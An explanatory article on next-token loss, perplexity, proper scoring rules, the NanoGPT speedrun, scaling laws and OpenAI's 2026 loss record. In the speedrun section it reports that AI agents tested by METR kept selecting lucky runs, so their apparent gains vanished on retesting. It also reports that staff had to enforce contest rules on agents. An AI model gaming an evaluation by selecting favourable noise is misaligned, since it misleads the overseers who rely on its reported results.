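# Prediction scores as a training and evaluation signal for AI systems

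## What a prediction score is and how it is used

A prediction score is a number that improves as a system gives higher probability to what turns out to be true. For a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the score measures how much probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. For a forecast about the world, such as a 70% chance that a bill will pass by March, it measures how close the stated probability was to the outcome.

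Such scores are easy to produce because nobody has to grade an essay or judge an argument. Predictions are checked against the next word of an existing document, or against the news. AI developers use these scores to train models and track progress, and some would give them a larger role. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should compare their models by such a score and use it to inform shared safety standards. How wise this is depends on whether systems that predict well also solve problems, are consistent, and have good effects on the people who use them.

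### From a text to probabilities

Before a language model processes a text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Vocabularies vary widely in size. In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers, with vocabularies ranging from 259 to about 250,000 tokens.

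The model itself is a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes the tokens so far and computes one raw number z for every entry in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, converts these into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. After "We waited on the pier because", the token " the" might get a probability of 0.5, and " we" and " it" might get less. Tens of thousands of absurd continuations share the rest.

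To score a model on an existing document, an evaluator runs it over the text and records the probability it gave to the actual token at each position. The model always continues from the actual token, even if it gave a different one a higher probability. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar game in which 60 people guessed the most likely next token in a passage of web text, saw the right answer, and guessed again. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Even the seven people with the most practice, who each made more than 500 guesses over roughly five hours, stayed around the human average.

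Counting correct guesses discards most of what the model computes. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 0.4 and another token 0.45 gets no credit, just like a model that gave the correct token a probability of one in a million. The usual score therefore uses the probability the model gave the correct token.

### Next-token loss and perplexity

Next-token loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token:

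L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token i | all tokens before it)

A lower score is better. The score is also called cross-entropy, log loss or log-perplexity. Suppose the sentence about the pier continues " the ferry was late", and a model gives those four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1.

| Token | Probability | Loss (−ln p) | Joint probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| " the" | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
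| " ferry" | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.125 |
| " was" | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.1 |
| " late" | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.01 |

The joint probability of the whole phrase is the product, 0.01. Over a few pages, the product becomes too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. This is one reason to use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Here the negative logarithms sum to 4.605, and the mean loss is 4.605 / 4 = 1.15.

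Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here exp(1.15) = 3.16. A model that gave each of the four tokens a probability of 1/3.16 would have had the same loss, so one can read perplexity as roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. Perplexity is 1 for a perfect predictor and V for a model that spreads its probability evenly over V tokens. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, advises treating the "number of options" as an intuition only, because real positions differ so much. The average doesn't show that, in the example, " was" added almost nothing to the total loss while " late" accounted for half of it.

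### Losses on different tokenizers and texts

Next-token loss is an average over tokens, so it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose a second tokenizer splits " ferry" into " fer" and "ry", and the model gives " fer" a probability of 0.25 and then "ry" a probability of almost 1. The phrase still has a probability of 0.01, so the prediction is no better. But the total loss of 4.605 is now averaged over five tokens instead of four, so the loss per token drops to 0.92 and the perplexity to 2.51.

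Even untrained models get different losses if their vocabularies differ in size. A model that assigns every token the same probability has a loss of ln V, where V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. This is about 5.6 for a vocabulary of 259 tokens and about 12.4 for one of 250,000. The model with the smaller vocabulary has a much lower loss, although neither model has learned to predict anything.

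The common remedy is bits per byte, which divides by the length of the text itself. A byte is the unit of computer storage that holds one English letter, and a bit of loss is what one gets by taking the logarithm to base 2. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × L / ln 2

The phrase " the ferry was late" has 19 bytes, counting spaces, so the model scores 0.35 bits per byte with either tokenizer. Compressing the text with the model could produce a file of about that size, compared with 8 bits per byte for uncompressed text.

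Bits per byte is not fully independent of the tokenizer, though many papers describe it that way. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this with untrained models, which scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens on English web text and about 117,000 on Russian. The usual tokenizers build their vocabulary by merging strings that often occur together, so giving every token equal probability favours common text even before the network has learned anything.

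They also prove that no metric can avoid this difficulty, because none can meet three desirable conditions at once: only the true probabilities score best, two systems that give every text the same probability get the same score, and untrained models tie. Suppose two untrained models, A and B, have tokenizers that lead to different predictions, and the text really follows A's predictions. Some model with A's tokenizer could copy B's predictions. The copy must score worse than A, because only the true probabilities score best, and the same as B, because its predictions are the same. So A and B do not tie. Bits per byte does not meet the third condition. It is a fair measure of which system encodes a given text in fewer bits, but a poor measure of how much the network learned in training.

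Changing the unit does not correct for differences between texts. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, ran Qwen3 models over news articles from 2026 and James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*. The model with 14 billion weights scored 0.60 bits per byte on the news and 1.87 on Joyce. A model with 0.6 billion weights scored 0.80 on the news, so comparing that score with the larger model's Joyce score would wrongly suggest that the smaller model is much better. Comparisons between languages also fail because scripts take up different amounts of storage. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) notes that a Khmer character typically needs three bytes where a Latin letter needs one, which lowers bits per byte for Khmer even when a model predicts both languages equally well. It recommends comparing the total loss on translations of the same sentences instead.

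According to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), OpenAI's published loss record covers 13 models tested on one fixed set of the company's own code, so differences in text don't affect the comparison. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) raises the concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

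### Forecasts of dated events

Forecasts of events can be scored without a tokenizer. A forecaster states a probability p that something will happen by a certain date, and the outcome y is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is (p − y)². The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so it is next-token loss with a vocabulary of two. Lower is better for both scores. A forecast of 0.7 for an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.09 and a log score of 0.36. If the event does not happen, the same forecast gets 0.49 and 1.20.

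Glenn Brier introduced his score in 1950 while looking for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Some rules that look sensible can be gamed. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the forecast p and the outcome y, a forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%, and so would do better by exaggerating.

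A proper scoring rule is one that a forecaster does best on, on average, only by stating its true probabilities (strictly speaking, "only" makes it a *strictly* proper rule). Let q be the true probability and p the stated one. Two lines show that both scores qualify:

The Brier score for a yes-or-no prediction is the squared difference between the predicted probability p and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens with probability q, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p = q.

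If an event has probability q and the forecast is p, the expected log score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is zero only at p = q.

The remaining term in the Brier formula, q(1 − q), is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. It is large for a coin toss and almost zero for tomorrow's sunrise, so a forecaster can get a good average score by answering easy questions. Scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*).

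Proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even on the same questions. Suppose nine out of ten events happen. A forecaster who says 0.99 every time has a mean Brier score of 0.098, which beats the 0.130 of a forecaster who says 0.7 every time. The log score reverses the order, 0.47 against 0.44, because it has no upper limit and penalizes the single confident miss very heavily. Propriety guarantees that the true probabilities get the best expected score, but it doesn't determine which of two flawed forecasters is better.

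### Training on the score and measuring with it

People use the same formula in training and evaluation. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the model to lower the score. To evaluate the finished model, people compute the score on text or questions that were not used in training.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. The weights start out random. The model predicts each next token in a batch of text, and each weight is then changed slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This repeats, batch by batch, through a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues documents and does little else reliably. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent. Developers first train it on examples of good responses, then largely use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, such as writing code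 that passes its tests, reaching a correct final answer, or getting a high mark from a second model that predicts human approval. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that pretraining equips the model with knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge. Next-token loss is normally measured on the base model, so it leaves out whatever post-training adds.

Training and evaluation need different data. A model can lower its loss on its training text by memorising it, so a low training loss is little evidence that the model will predict new text well. Developers therefore keep some text out of training and measure the loss only on this held-out text. To avoid text the Qwen3 models had trained on, Greene chose news articles that appeared a year after the models' release. Forecasting systems need the same precaution, because a question about an election doesn't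 test forecasting if the training text contains the result.

### Coherence and long-term effects

Whether a system that predicts well is also coherent is a separate matter, and the word covers several things that can come apart.

A long text is coherent when its parts fit together, so that a character who dies in chapter two is still dead in chapter nine. Next-token loss tests a model's coherence only indirectly, because a model scored on a novel always predicts from the novelist's own text and never has to continue from its own mistakes.

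A system's beliefs are coherent when its stated probabilities, or the facts its answers imply, agree with one another. True probabilities always agree, so a perfect forecaster would be coherent. An imperfect forecaster may be incoherent and still score better than a coherent one. Suppose a bill has a 0.7 chance of passing. A forecaster who gives 0.6 for "passes" and 0.4 for "fails" is coherent. Another who gives 0.7 and 0.35 is incoherent, because the two add up to more than 1, but has the lower (better) expected Brier score on both questions.

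Coherence of action means that an agent, a system that carries out long tasks in many steps, keeps to its goal and its earlier decisions. An agent that sets a budget at step 10 and overspends at step 400 has failed to do this, even if each step looked sensible by itself.

All the scores above also assume that the model did not influence the text or the event. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) presents scoring as a game in which the forecaster quotes its probabilities and Nature then reveals the outcome. Held-out text meets this assumption because somebody wrote it without the model's help. The two-line proof also relies on it, because it treats q as fixed while p varies. If a widely read forecast of a bank run makes the run more likely, then q depends on p, the slope of the expected Brier score gains an extra term, and the honest forecast may no longer score best.

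An assistant in daily use changes what people write, what they decide and what they learn to do for themselves. Long-term effects are what a system's outputs do to its users, their work and the world over weeks or years. They include whether a student who relied on a chatbot all term can solve the problems alone, and whether code that an agent wrote in May is still usable in December. Held-out text cannot contain these outcomes, because they occur only after people use the system.

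## The NanoGPT speedrun and why a fixed score makes progress fast

The NanoGPT speedrun is an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips and must reach a next-token loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The target comes from Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, who in May 2024 took 45 minutes to train a copy of the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million weights. By October 2026 the record was 6.7 seconds, about 400 times faster.

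Keller Jordan, Jeremy Bernstein and colleagues set out the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024). Contestants must not change the stream of training or validation tokens, and they must show over repeated runs that their average loss meets the target. Almost everything else is allowed. The fixed tokens matter because loss per token depends on the tokenizer. In January 2025 one contestant switched to a tokenizer with a vocabulary almost half the size and reached the target in 2.77 minutes, when the official record was 2.99. The organisers list this run as notable but don't count it as a record.

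| Date | Time | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | Karpathy's version |
| October 2024 | 24.9 min | The Muon optimizer |
| November 2024 | 5.03 min | Faster code for attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to earlier ones |
| January 2025 | 2.99 min | Several changes to attention and the optimizer |
| March 2026 | 1.43 min | Dozens of gains, mostly below 3% each |
| By October 2026 | 39.9 s | Lower-precision arithmetic, a table of short token sequences and other changes |
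| October 2026 | 6.7 s | Hints from a much larger table |

Few of these gains needed a deep idea. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, classified the 77 records up to March 2026, which together made training 31 times faster. Shallow and moderate changes accounted for a factor of about 21. The November 2024 record, for instance, cut the time by 30%, essentially by adopting a newly released software library. The contest made it easy to find out which of many modest ideas worked, partly because of several properties of the score.

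### A grade for every token

When a language model trains on a 1,000-token passage, it makes 1,000 predictions in one pass, because the text already contains the earlier tokens that each prediction needs. Each prediction gets its own grade, whereas an agent that works for six hours on a programming task typically gets one pass-or-fail grade at the end.

The speedrun's final test scores a model on 10,485,760 predictions. Pass-or-fail tests of long tasks cannot produce nearly as many results. Suppose a new agent passes 52% of tasks and the old one passed 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, an evaluator would need nearly 10,000 attempts by each agent. At six hours per attempt, each agent would have to work for almost seven years.

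In a July note on measuring agents, METR (2026) recommends continuous scores because they reveal a difference between two models with fewer observations. Pass/fail scoring gives the same score to a program that almost works and one that does nothing.

The ten million grades are not independent evidence, though. Once the text shows that an article is about a ferry strike, many of the model's later predictions improve together. Many of the grades are also for routine words, and are weak evidence of whether the model could, for example, repair a program.

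### No human grader

Jordan and colleagues also state the goal as a single inequality. The model must give the validation text a probability of at least

exp(−3.28 × 10,485,760)

which is a decimal point followed by almost 15 million zeros. A computer can check this without anyone reading a word of the text.

The check is also cheap. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), put the price of 3.04 hours on a machine with eight H100s at about $73. At that rate, a three-minute run costs $1.20 and a 6.7-second run less than five cents, excluding set-up time, so a contestant with a modest budget can test hundreds of ideas. METR notes that developers of the largest models may have to spend millions of dollars on computation before they learn whether a change to pretraining helped.

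The contest still needs human judgement, because somebody must decide whether a submission obeys the rules and is worth adopting. METR estimates that the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the changes its best-performing agents made.

### A slope that training can follow

Next-token loss also tells the training procedure how to change each weight. The slope of the loss with respect to zᵢ, the raw number behind each probability pᵢ, is

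∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all others. In the example of the late ferry, the model gave " late" a probability of 0.1, so the slope for " late" is −0.9, and raising its raw number would lower the loss quickly. For " was", with a probability of 0.8, the slope is only −0.2. Training makes large corrections where the model was badly wrong and small ones where it was nearly right. A standard procedure called backpropagation works backwards from these slopes to find the slope for every weight in the network.

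A pass-or-fail grade has no useful slope, because a tiny change to one of the model's weights almost never turns a failing program into a passing one. Reinforcement learning can still use such a grade, but it needs many attempts to get the information that one backward pass through the network provides about a text.

Muon improves how training uses the slopes. An optimizer is the rule that turns slopes into changes to the weights. Adam, the most common one, scales the change to each weight separately. Muon, which Jordan and Bernstein introduced in October 2024, works on a whole matrix of weights at once. It combines recent slopes into a matrix G, which one can write as

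G = U S Vᵀ

Here U and V contain directions in which the weights could change, and S contains the strength of the change in each direction. Usually a few directions are much stronger than the rest. Muon replaces G with approximately UVᵀ, which makes all the strengths roughly equal, so the model also learns the weaker directions.

Computing U and V exactly would take too long. Muon instead applies a short formula five times, which turns each strength s into

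3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

Strengths of 0.1 and 0.5 become 0.71 and 0.77. Jordan and colleagues report that a model learns about 1.5 times as much from each training example with Muon as with Adam, and that Muon adds less than 2% to the running time.

Nobody can differentiate the loss with respect to an idea like Muon, so the contestants work by trial and error. The continuous score also helps them, because it shows that a change that lowers the loss from 3.30 to 3.29 is worth keeping even though it misses the target. A pass-or-fail result would hide that improvement.

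### Small gains are visible

Two runs of the same training program don't end at exactly the same loss, because the weights start out random and the chips don't always do their arithmetic in the same order. So the rules require enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that the average loss is no higher than 3.28. Since runs are short and vary little, contestants can meet this standard even for very small improvements, such as a 2025 record that cut the time from 169 seconds to 168.7.

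Small gains add up, since about 70 successive cuts of 1% would halve the time. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contestants had already used up a long list of known techniques, and the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025. Three months later it had fallen to 2 minutes 20 seconds.

A strict test for each submission becomes weaker if people try many versions and submit only the best. A version whose true average is right at the limit passes by luck about one time in a hundred, so somebody who tests 100 such versions has a 63% chance of at least one false pass. METR saw this kind of error when it let agents work on the speedrun for long periods. The best scores of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, kept improving during their runs, but when METR tested their final programs again, neither was faster than the starting point,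 because the agents had picked lucky runs. Repeating the tests was practical because training took less than two minutes.

### From small models to large ones

A small, cheap experiment is useful to the developer of a large model only if its result holds at larger scale, as several speedrun results have. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, adopted Muon. Jordan and colleagues scaled up the October 2024 version of the speedrun to 1.5 billion weights and matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. This cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's program.

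Karpathy later built many of the contest's improvements into nanochat, his program for training a small chatbot from scratch. In January 2026 he reported using it to train a model, for about $73, that beat the original GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. OpenAI's training run had cost roughly $43,000. The test result is better evidence of progress than another low loss would be, because the contestants had not been optimizing for those tests.

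The belief that small runs are informative is older than the speedrun. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, trained models of many sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve. With enough data, it depended on the number of weights N as

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the number of weights thus lowers the loss by about 5%, whether the model is small or large. Similar formulas hold for the amount of training text and for computation. A developer could fit the curve to small training runs and use it to predict the loss of a large one before starting it.

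Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), put model size and data into one formula. They trained more than 400 models and fitted

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict a text perfectly. The second term is the cost of having a finite model, and the third is the cost of having finite data.

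DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99 for Gopher. Most of the avoidable loss comes from the last term, so Gopher was too large for its data. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla outscored Gopher on most tests, including by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge.

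Kaplan and colleagues had concluded from their own smooth curves that developers should spend most of any extra computation on larger models, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing model size and data in equal proportion. Hoffmann's team traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, the size of each training step, which should shrink towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule for runs of different lengths, which made training on less data look worse than it needed to. This flaw in the small experiments contributed to bad advice about large models, even though the curves fitted well.

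A scaling law also describes only one recipe. A developer choosing between two recipes needs to know whether the one that does better at small scale will still do better at large scale, and it may not, because the curves may cross. In *DataDecide* (2025), Ian Magnusson and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) tested this for the choice of training data. They trained models on 25 collections of text, at sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights and with three random starting points. They used the small models to predict which of two collections would produce the better 1-billion-weight model, judged by accuracy on ten benchmarks.

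Ranking the collections by their 150-million-weight models was right for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight methods that fitted scaling laws to models of several sizes did no better for the same amount of computation.

The choice of score also mattered. On hard multiple-choice questions, small models barely beat guessing, so their accuracy is almost useless for comparing training data. The probability they give to the correct answer is more informative, because it can rise well before they start choosing that answer. Using scores of this kind and 0.01% of the large models' computation, Magnusson and colleagues could predict more than 80% of comparisons on several benchmarks, including MMLU and two programming tests. These scores measure how well models predict test answers rather than ordinary web text. The result doesn't show that loss on web text would work equally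 well, since models with the same loss can differ in ability.

An error rate of one in five is tolerable for a first screening of data, but less acceptable for a developer about to commit to a single expensive run. A model with 1 billion weights is also still small.

The speedrun has the same weakness, as Jordan and colleagues acknowledge. They expect that some of the contest's methods won't scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, such as a cap on the raw numbers zᵢ. METR likewise warns that what helps at 124 million weights may not matter at 100 billion. The contest could also reject an idea that would help a large model, because it rewards only speed on a tiny one. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an analysis by Hans Gundlach that uses the speedrun to measure progress in training methods, draws on earlier experiments in which the benefits of new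 methods grew with the amount of computation.

### AI agents in the speedrun

An agent that can edit a program, run it and read the loss can repeat this cycle without waiting for anyone. This makes the speedrun a natural test of automated research.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 19 tasks. In each, the agent received the program behind one record and had to reproduce the next improvement. The agents struggled even though the improvements were already known and even when they had detailed hints about what to change.

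By April 2026 the official history credited four records to AI agents, each with a human co-contributor. METR judged all four to be real but not deep improvements, like most of the recent human records. One agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the program's settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR also mentions that Karpathy's autoresearch, another project in which agents run the experiments, sped up nanochat.

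To compare agents with people on cost, METR interviewed two prolific contestants, whose answers implied that each 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours of work, or $2,400. It then ran six long agent experiments, starting from a March 2026 record, to estimate the budget above which a person would be the better investment. For the best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, that budget was a few thousand dollars, beyond which the agent ran out of useful ideas faster than a person would. The human figure is rough because it rests largely on two interviews.

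A separate track of the contest fixes the model and the data. Contestants change only the optimizer and related settings, and try to reach a target loss in as few training steps as possible. The AI company Prime Intellect let two programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, work on this track for two weeks (*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, 2026). Together they made about 10,000 runs. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline.

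The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, and they relied heavily on methods that human contestants had posted during those two weeks. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. The agents also tended to keep adding components without checking whether the old ones still helped. When Claude Code removed some, its record improved by about 20 steps. Staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent.

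Newer models have done much better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models over 153 runs. It measures how far each model gets from a baseline of 3,290 steps toward the human record, which had fallen to 2,600 by then. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, or 82% of the way, while GPT-5.5 got 8% of the way. Run time explains part of the difference, since Fable 5's best run lasted almost nine days and GPT-5.5's about one. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had reached 3,010 steps, or 41% of the way, which is still five times as far as GPT-5.5 got.

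The official record lists only successes, so it is a poor guide to how efficient the research was. If a contestant tries 50 ideas and one works, the record shows only that one. METR points out that nobody outside the teams knows how many failed attempts preceded the four agent records, how much computation they took or how closely people directed the work. Prime Intellect published the logs of its roughly 10,000 runs, so others can count the failures for those two agents.

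### Tuning to one validation set

Every contestant since 2024 has tested on the same ten million tokens of validation text. The rules forbid training on this text, but contestants still use it to decide which ideas to keep. After nearly 100 records, some of the gains may be specific to it.

Some records are openly tailored to the test. One shortened the time slightly by ruling out, during validation, tokens that could not come next. Another limited the number of documents in a batch to match FineWeb. Both changes are legitimate under the rules, but the second might not help on other text.

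The 6.7-second record comes from *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026). Brunborg observed that web text repeats itself, and that models learn little from a passage they have seen only a few times. He used the machine's CPUs, which are mostly idle, to build a table from 37 billion tokens of training data, listing which tokens followed each short sequence. During training and testing, the model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. For example, after "If you prick us, do we not", the table can supply " bleed".

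The validation text includes passages from *The Merchant of Venice*, *Moby-Dick* and the Book of Revelation, each appearing between one and five times in the table's source text. Without hints, a model has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6 on these passages, which means it typically gives the correct token a probability of 1% to 3%. With hints, the loss falls to 0.03 to 0.19, or a probability of 83% to 97%. Most of the total gain comes from ordinary phrases, such as birthday wishes and advertisements, and little of it comes from famous passages.

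The table does improve prediction of new web pages, because they will also contain old phrases. But the contest's target loss of 3.28 originally measured what a network had learned in 45 minutes, and it now measures a network together with a very large table. The network has had only a few seconds of training, and the table can store much of what it would otherwise have to memorise. The network may well be worse than Karpathy's at anything the table doesn't cover, and we can't rule that out from the loss alone.

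## OpenAI's published loss record, 2022 to 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the next-token loss of the base models it has trained since GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. It measured all of them on the same held-out text from its own code. Less than two weeks later, Kaplan (2026) noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers of leading models rarely share such figures. Kaplan, whose team described the smooth scaling curves of 2020, is now chief science officer of the rival company Anthropic and published Anthropic's loss curve in reply.

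overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The last figure is the level of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model. GPT-4.5 lies in between, at about 0.88, and an unreleased internal model has the lowest loss, at about 0.73.

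These numbers must be logarithms of perplexity, because perplexity is never below 1, although some press reports, including *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), call them perplexities. Raschka explains that the chart uses the natural logarithm, so GPT-3.5's perplexity was e^0.99 = 2.69, and GPT-6.2 Astra's is e^0.76 = 2.14. The geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 47%.

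Whether this is a large improvement depends on how predictable the code is. Some loss would remain even for a perfect predictor, and nobody knows how much. OpenAI would have removed almost half of GPT-3.5's avoidable loss if that minimum were 0.5, but less than a third if it were 0.2.

### Why a better predictor might be more intelligent

Pachocki argues that modern AI's many techniques mostly use intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. He treats "compressor" and "predictor" as equivalent, which is mathematically justified.

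A method from the 1970s called arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a copy of the model. The sender takes the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The actual first token marks out one stretch, which the sender divides among the possible second tokens, and so on. For " the ferry was late", with the actual token always first in line, the stretches would be:

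| Token | Probability | Stretch |
|---|---|---|
| " the" | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| " ferry" | 0.25 | 0 to 0.125 |
| " was" | 0.8 | 0 to 0.1 |
| " late" | 0.1 | 0 to 0.01 |

The final stretch is as wide as the joint probability of the phrase. Seven binary digits can identify a range inside it, because 1/128 is less than 0.01. The receiver runs the same model, makes the same divisions and recovers the tokens. In general, the compressed text is almost exactly as long as the total loss in bits. A 1,000-token file of OpenAI's code would therefore take about 1,430 bits with GPT-3.5 and 1,100 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

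A compressor also implies predictions. If it needs 20 bits for a text and 23 for the same text plus one more word, the extra 3 bits imply a probability of 1/8 for that word. This doesn't work for every compressor, because with some, adding a word can make the file shorter, which would imply a probability above 1. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026), by researchers at New York University and Cornell Tech, proves that good next-token predictors are equivalent to good compression schemes of one kind, called monotone.

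The receiver also needs the model, which may be far larger than the text. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a strict count of the compressed size would include the model's weights, but that their contribution becomes negligible if the model compresses enough text.

None of this proves that a good compressor is intelligent. The argument for that claim is that some text is hard to predict without understanding it. Suppose a program includes a test that the sum of 3, 4 and 5 equals 12, and a model has to predict the "12". A model that can add can put almost all its probability on "12", while one that has only learned that a number comes next must spread its probability over many numbers. A large body of code or prose contains many places like this, so a model that keeps lowering its loss should eventually have to learn whatever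 makes them predictable.

Memory lowers the loss too, though, as the table of word sequences in the 6.7-second speedrun record did. And a model can learn something important without much effect on the average. If one token in a thousand requires real reasoning, and a new model raises its probability on those tokens from 1% to 90%, the loss falls by only

ln(0.90 / 0.01) / 1000 = 0.0045

which is about 2% of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

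The practical case for loss is probably stronger. A benchmark measures an ability that somebody thought to test, while loss on varied text depends on every ability that helps predict it, including ones nobody has named. A developer could therefore notice that a model has improved before knowing what it can do.

Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once most of them answer nearly every question correctly. According to Abu-Fadel, Pachocki writes that tests of specific abilities quickly become less useful as models improve, while perplexity has remained "informative". Loss also has a minimum, but the large drop in 2026 suggests that OpenAI's models hadn't reached it.

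### Earlier evidence from public models

Two years earlier, Huang and colleagues had tested the link between compression and ability on 31 public base models from many organisations. They measured ability with 12 benchmarks in three areas: knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics. They measured compression by the models' loss on roughly 100 million characters of text for each area, taken from web pages, Python code and mathematics papers. They reported the loss in bits per character, which works like bits per byte. The text dated from June to October 2023, so the models were unlikely to have trained on it.

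Across all three areas, the correlation between a model's average benchmark score and its bits per character was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. The scores typically differed from the fitted line by about three percentage points. Within each area, the correlation was around −0.95, and even two models with unusual designs fell close to the line.

High correlations are easier to get when the models differ a lot. The general-purpose models ranged from 7 billion to 72 billion weights, and larger models tend to be better at both prediction and tests. The correlation therefore doesn't show that lowering a model's loss would raise its scores as much as the fitted line would predict. It is also less helpful for choosing between two models with similar losses, because an error of three points could reverse their ranking.

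The study did show one clear advantage of loss over benchmarks. Three models in the Qwen series, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did better on mathematics than their compression predicted. A separate check suggested that they had trained on material from two of the benchmarks, possibly including test questions, and the team left them out of the mathematics fit. Leaked test material is easier to replace when measuring loss, because new text appears every day.

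Huang and colleagues found a much weaker correlation when they compared mathematics scores with the loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with the loss on code. OpenAI's figures come from code alone, so this result suggests that they are a better guide to programming than to, say, medicine. There is some evidence against this, because Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared models' losses with a broad capability index and found similar results whether the losses came from code, web text or mixed training data.

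Later work on programming found a different relationship. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) first repeated the earlier comparison with newer code models and found no clear correlation. They suspected the tests were at fault. Base models often answer in the wrong format or leave a placeholder where the program should be, and some developers mix test-like tasks into pretraining data, which raises scores.

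The team therefore gave every model brief extra training on 4,995 examples, intended to teach the answer format without adding knowledge. On one benchmark, this cut the number of empty answers from StarCoder2-3B, a small code model, from 136 to 1. The team then tested the models on a wider set of tasks, including explaining and repairing programs in several languages. The correlation returned, at −0.956, but it was now between loss and the logarithm of the score, so equal drops in loss multiplied the score by equal factors instead of adding equal numbers of points.

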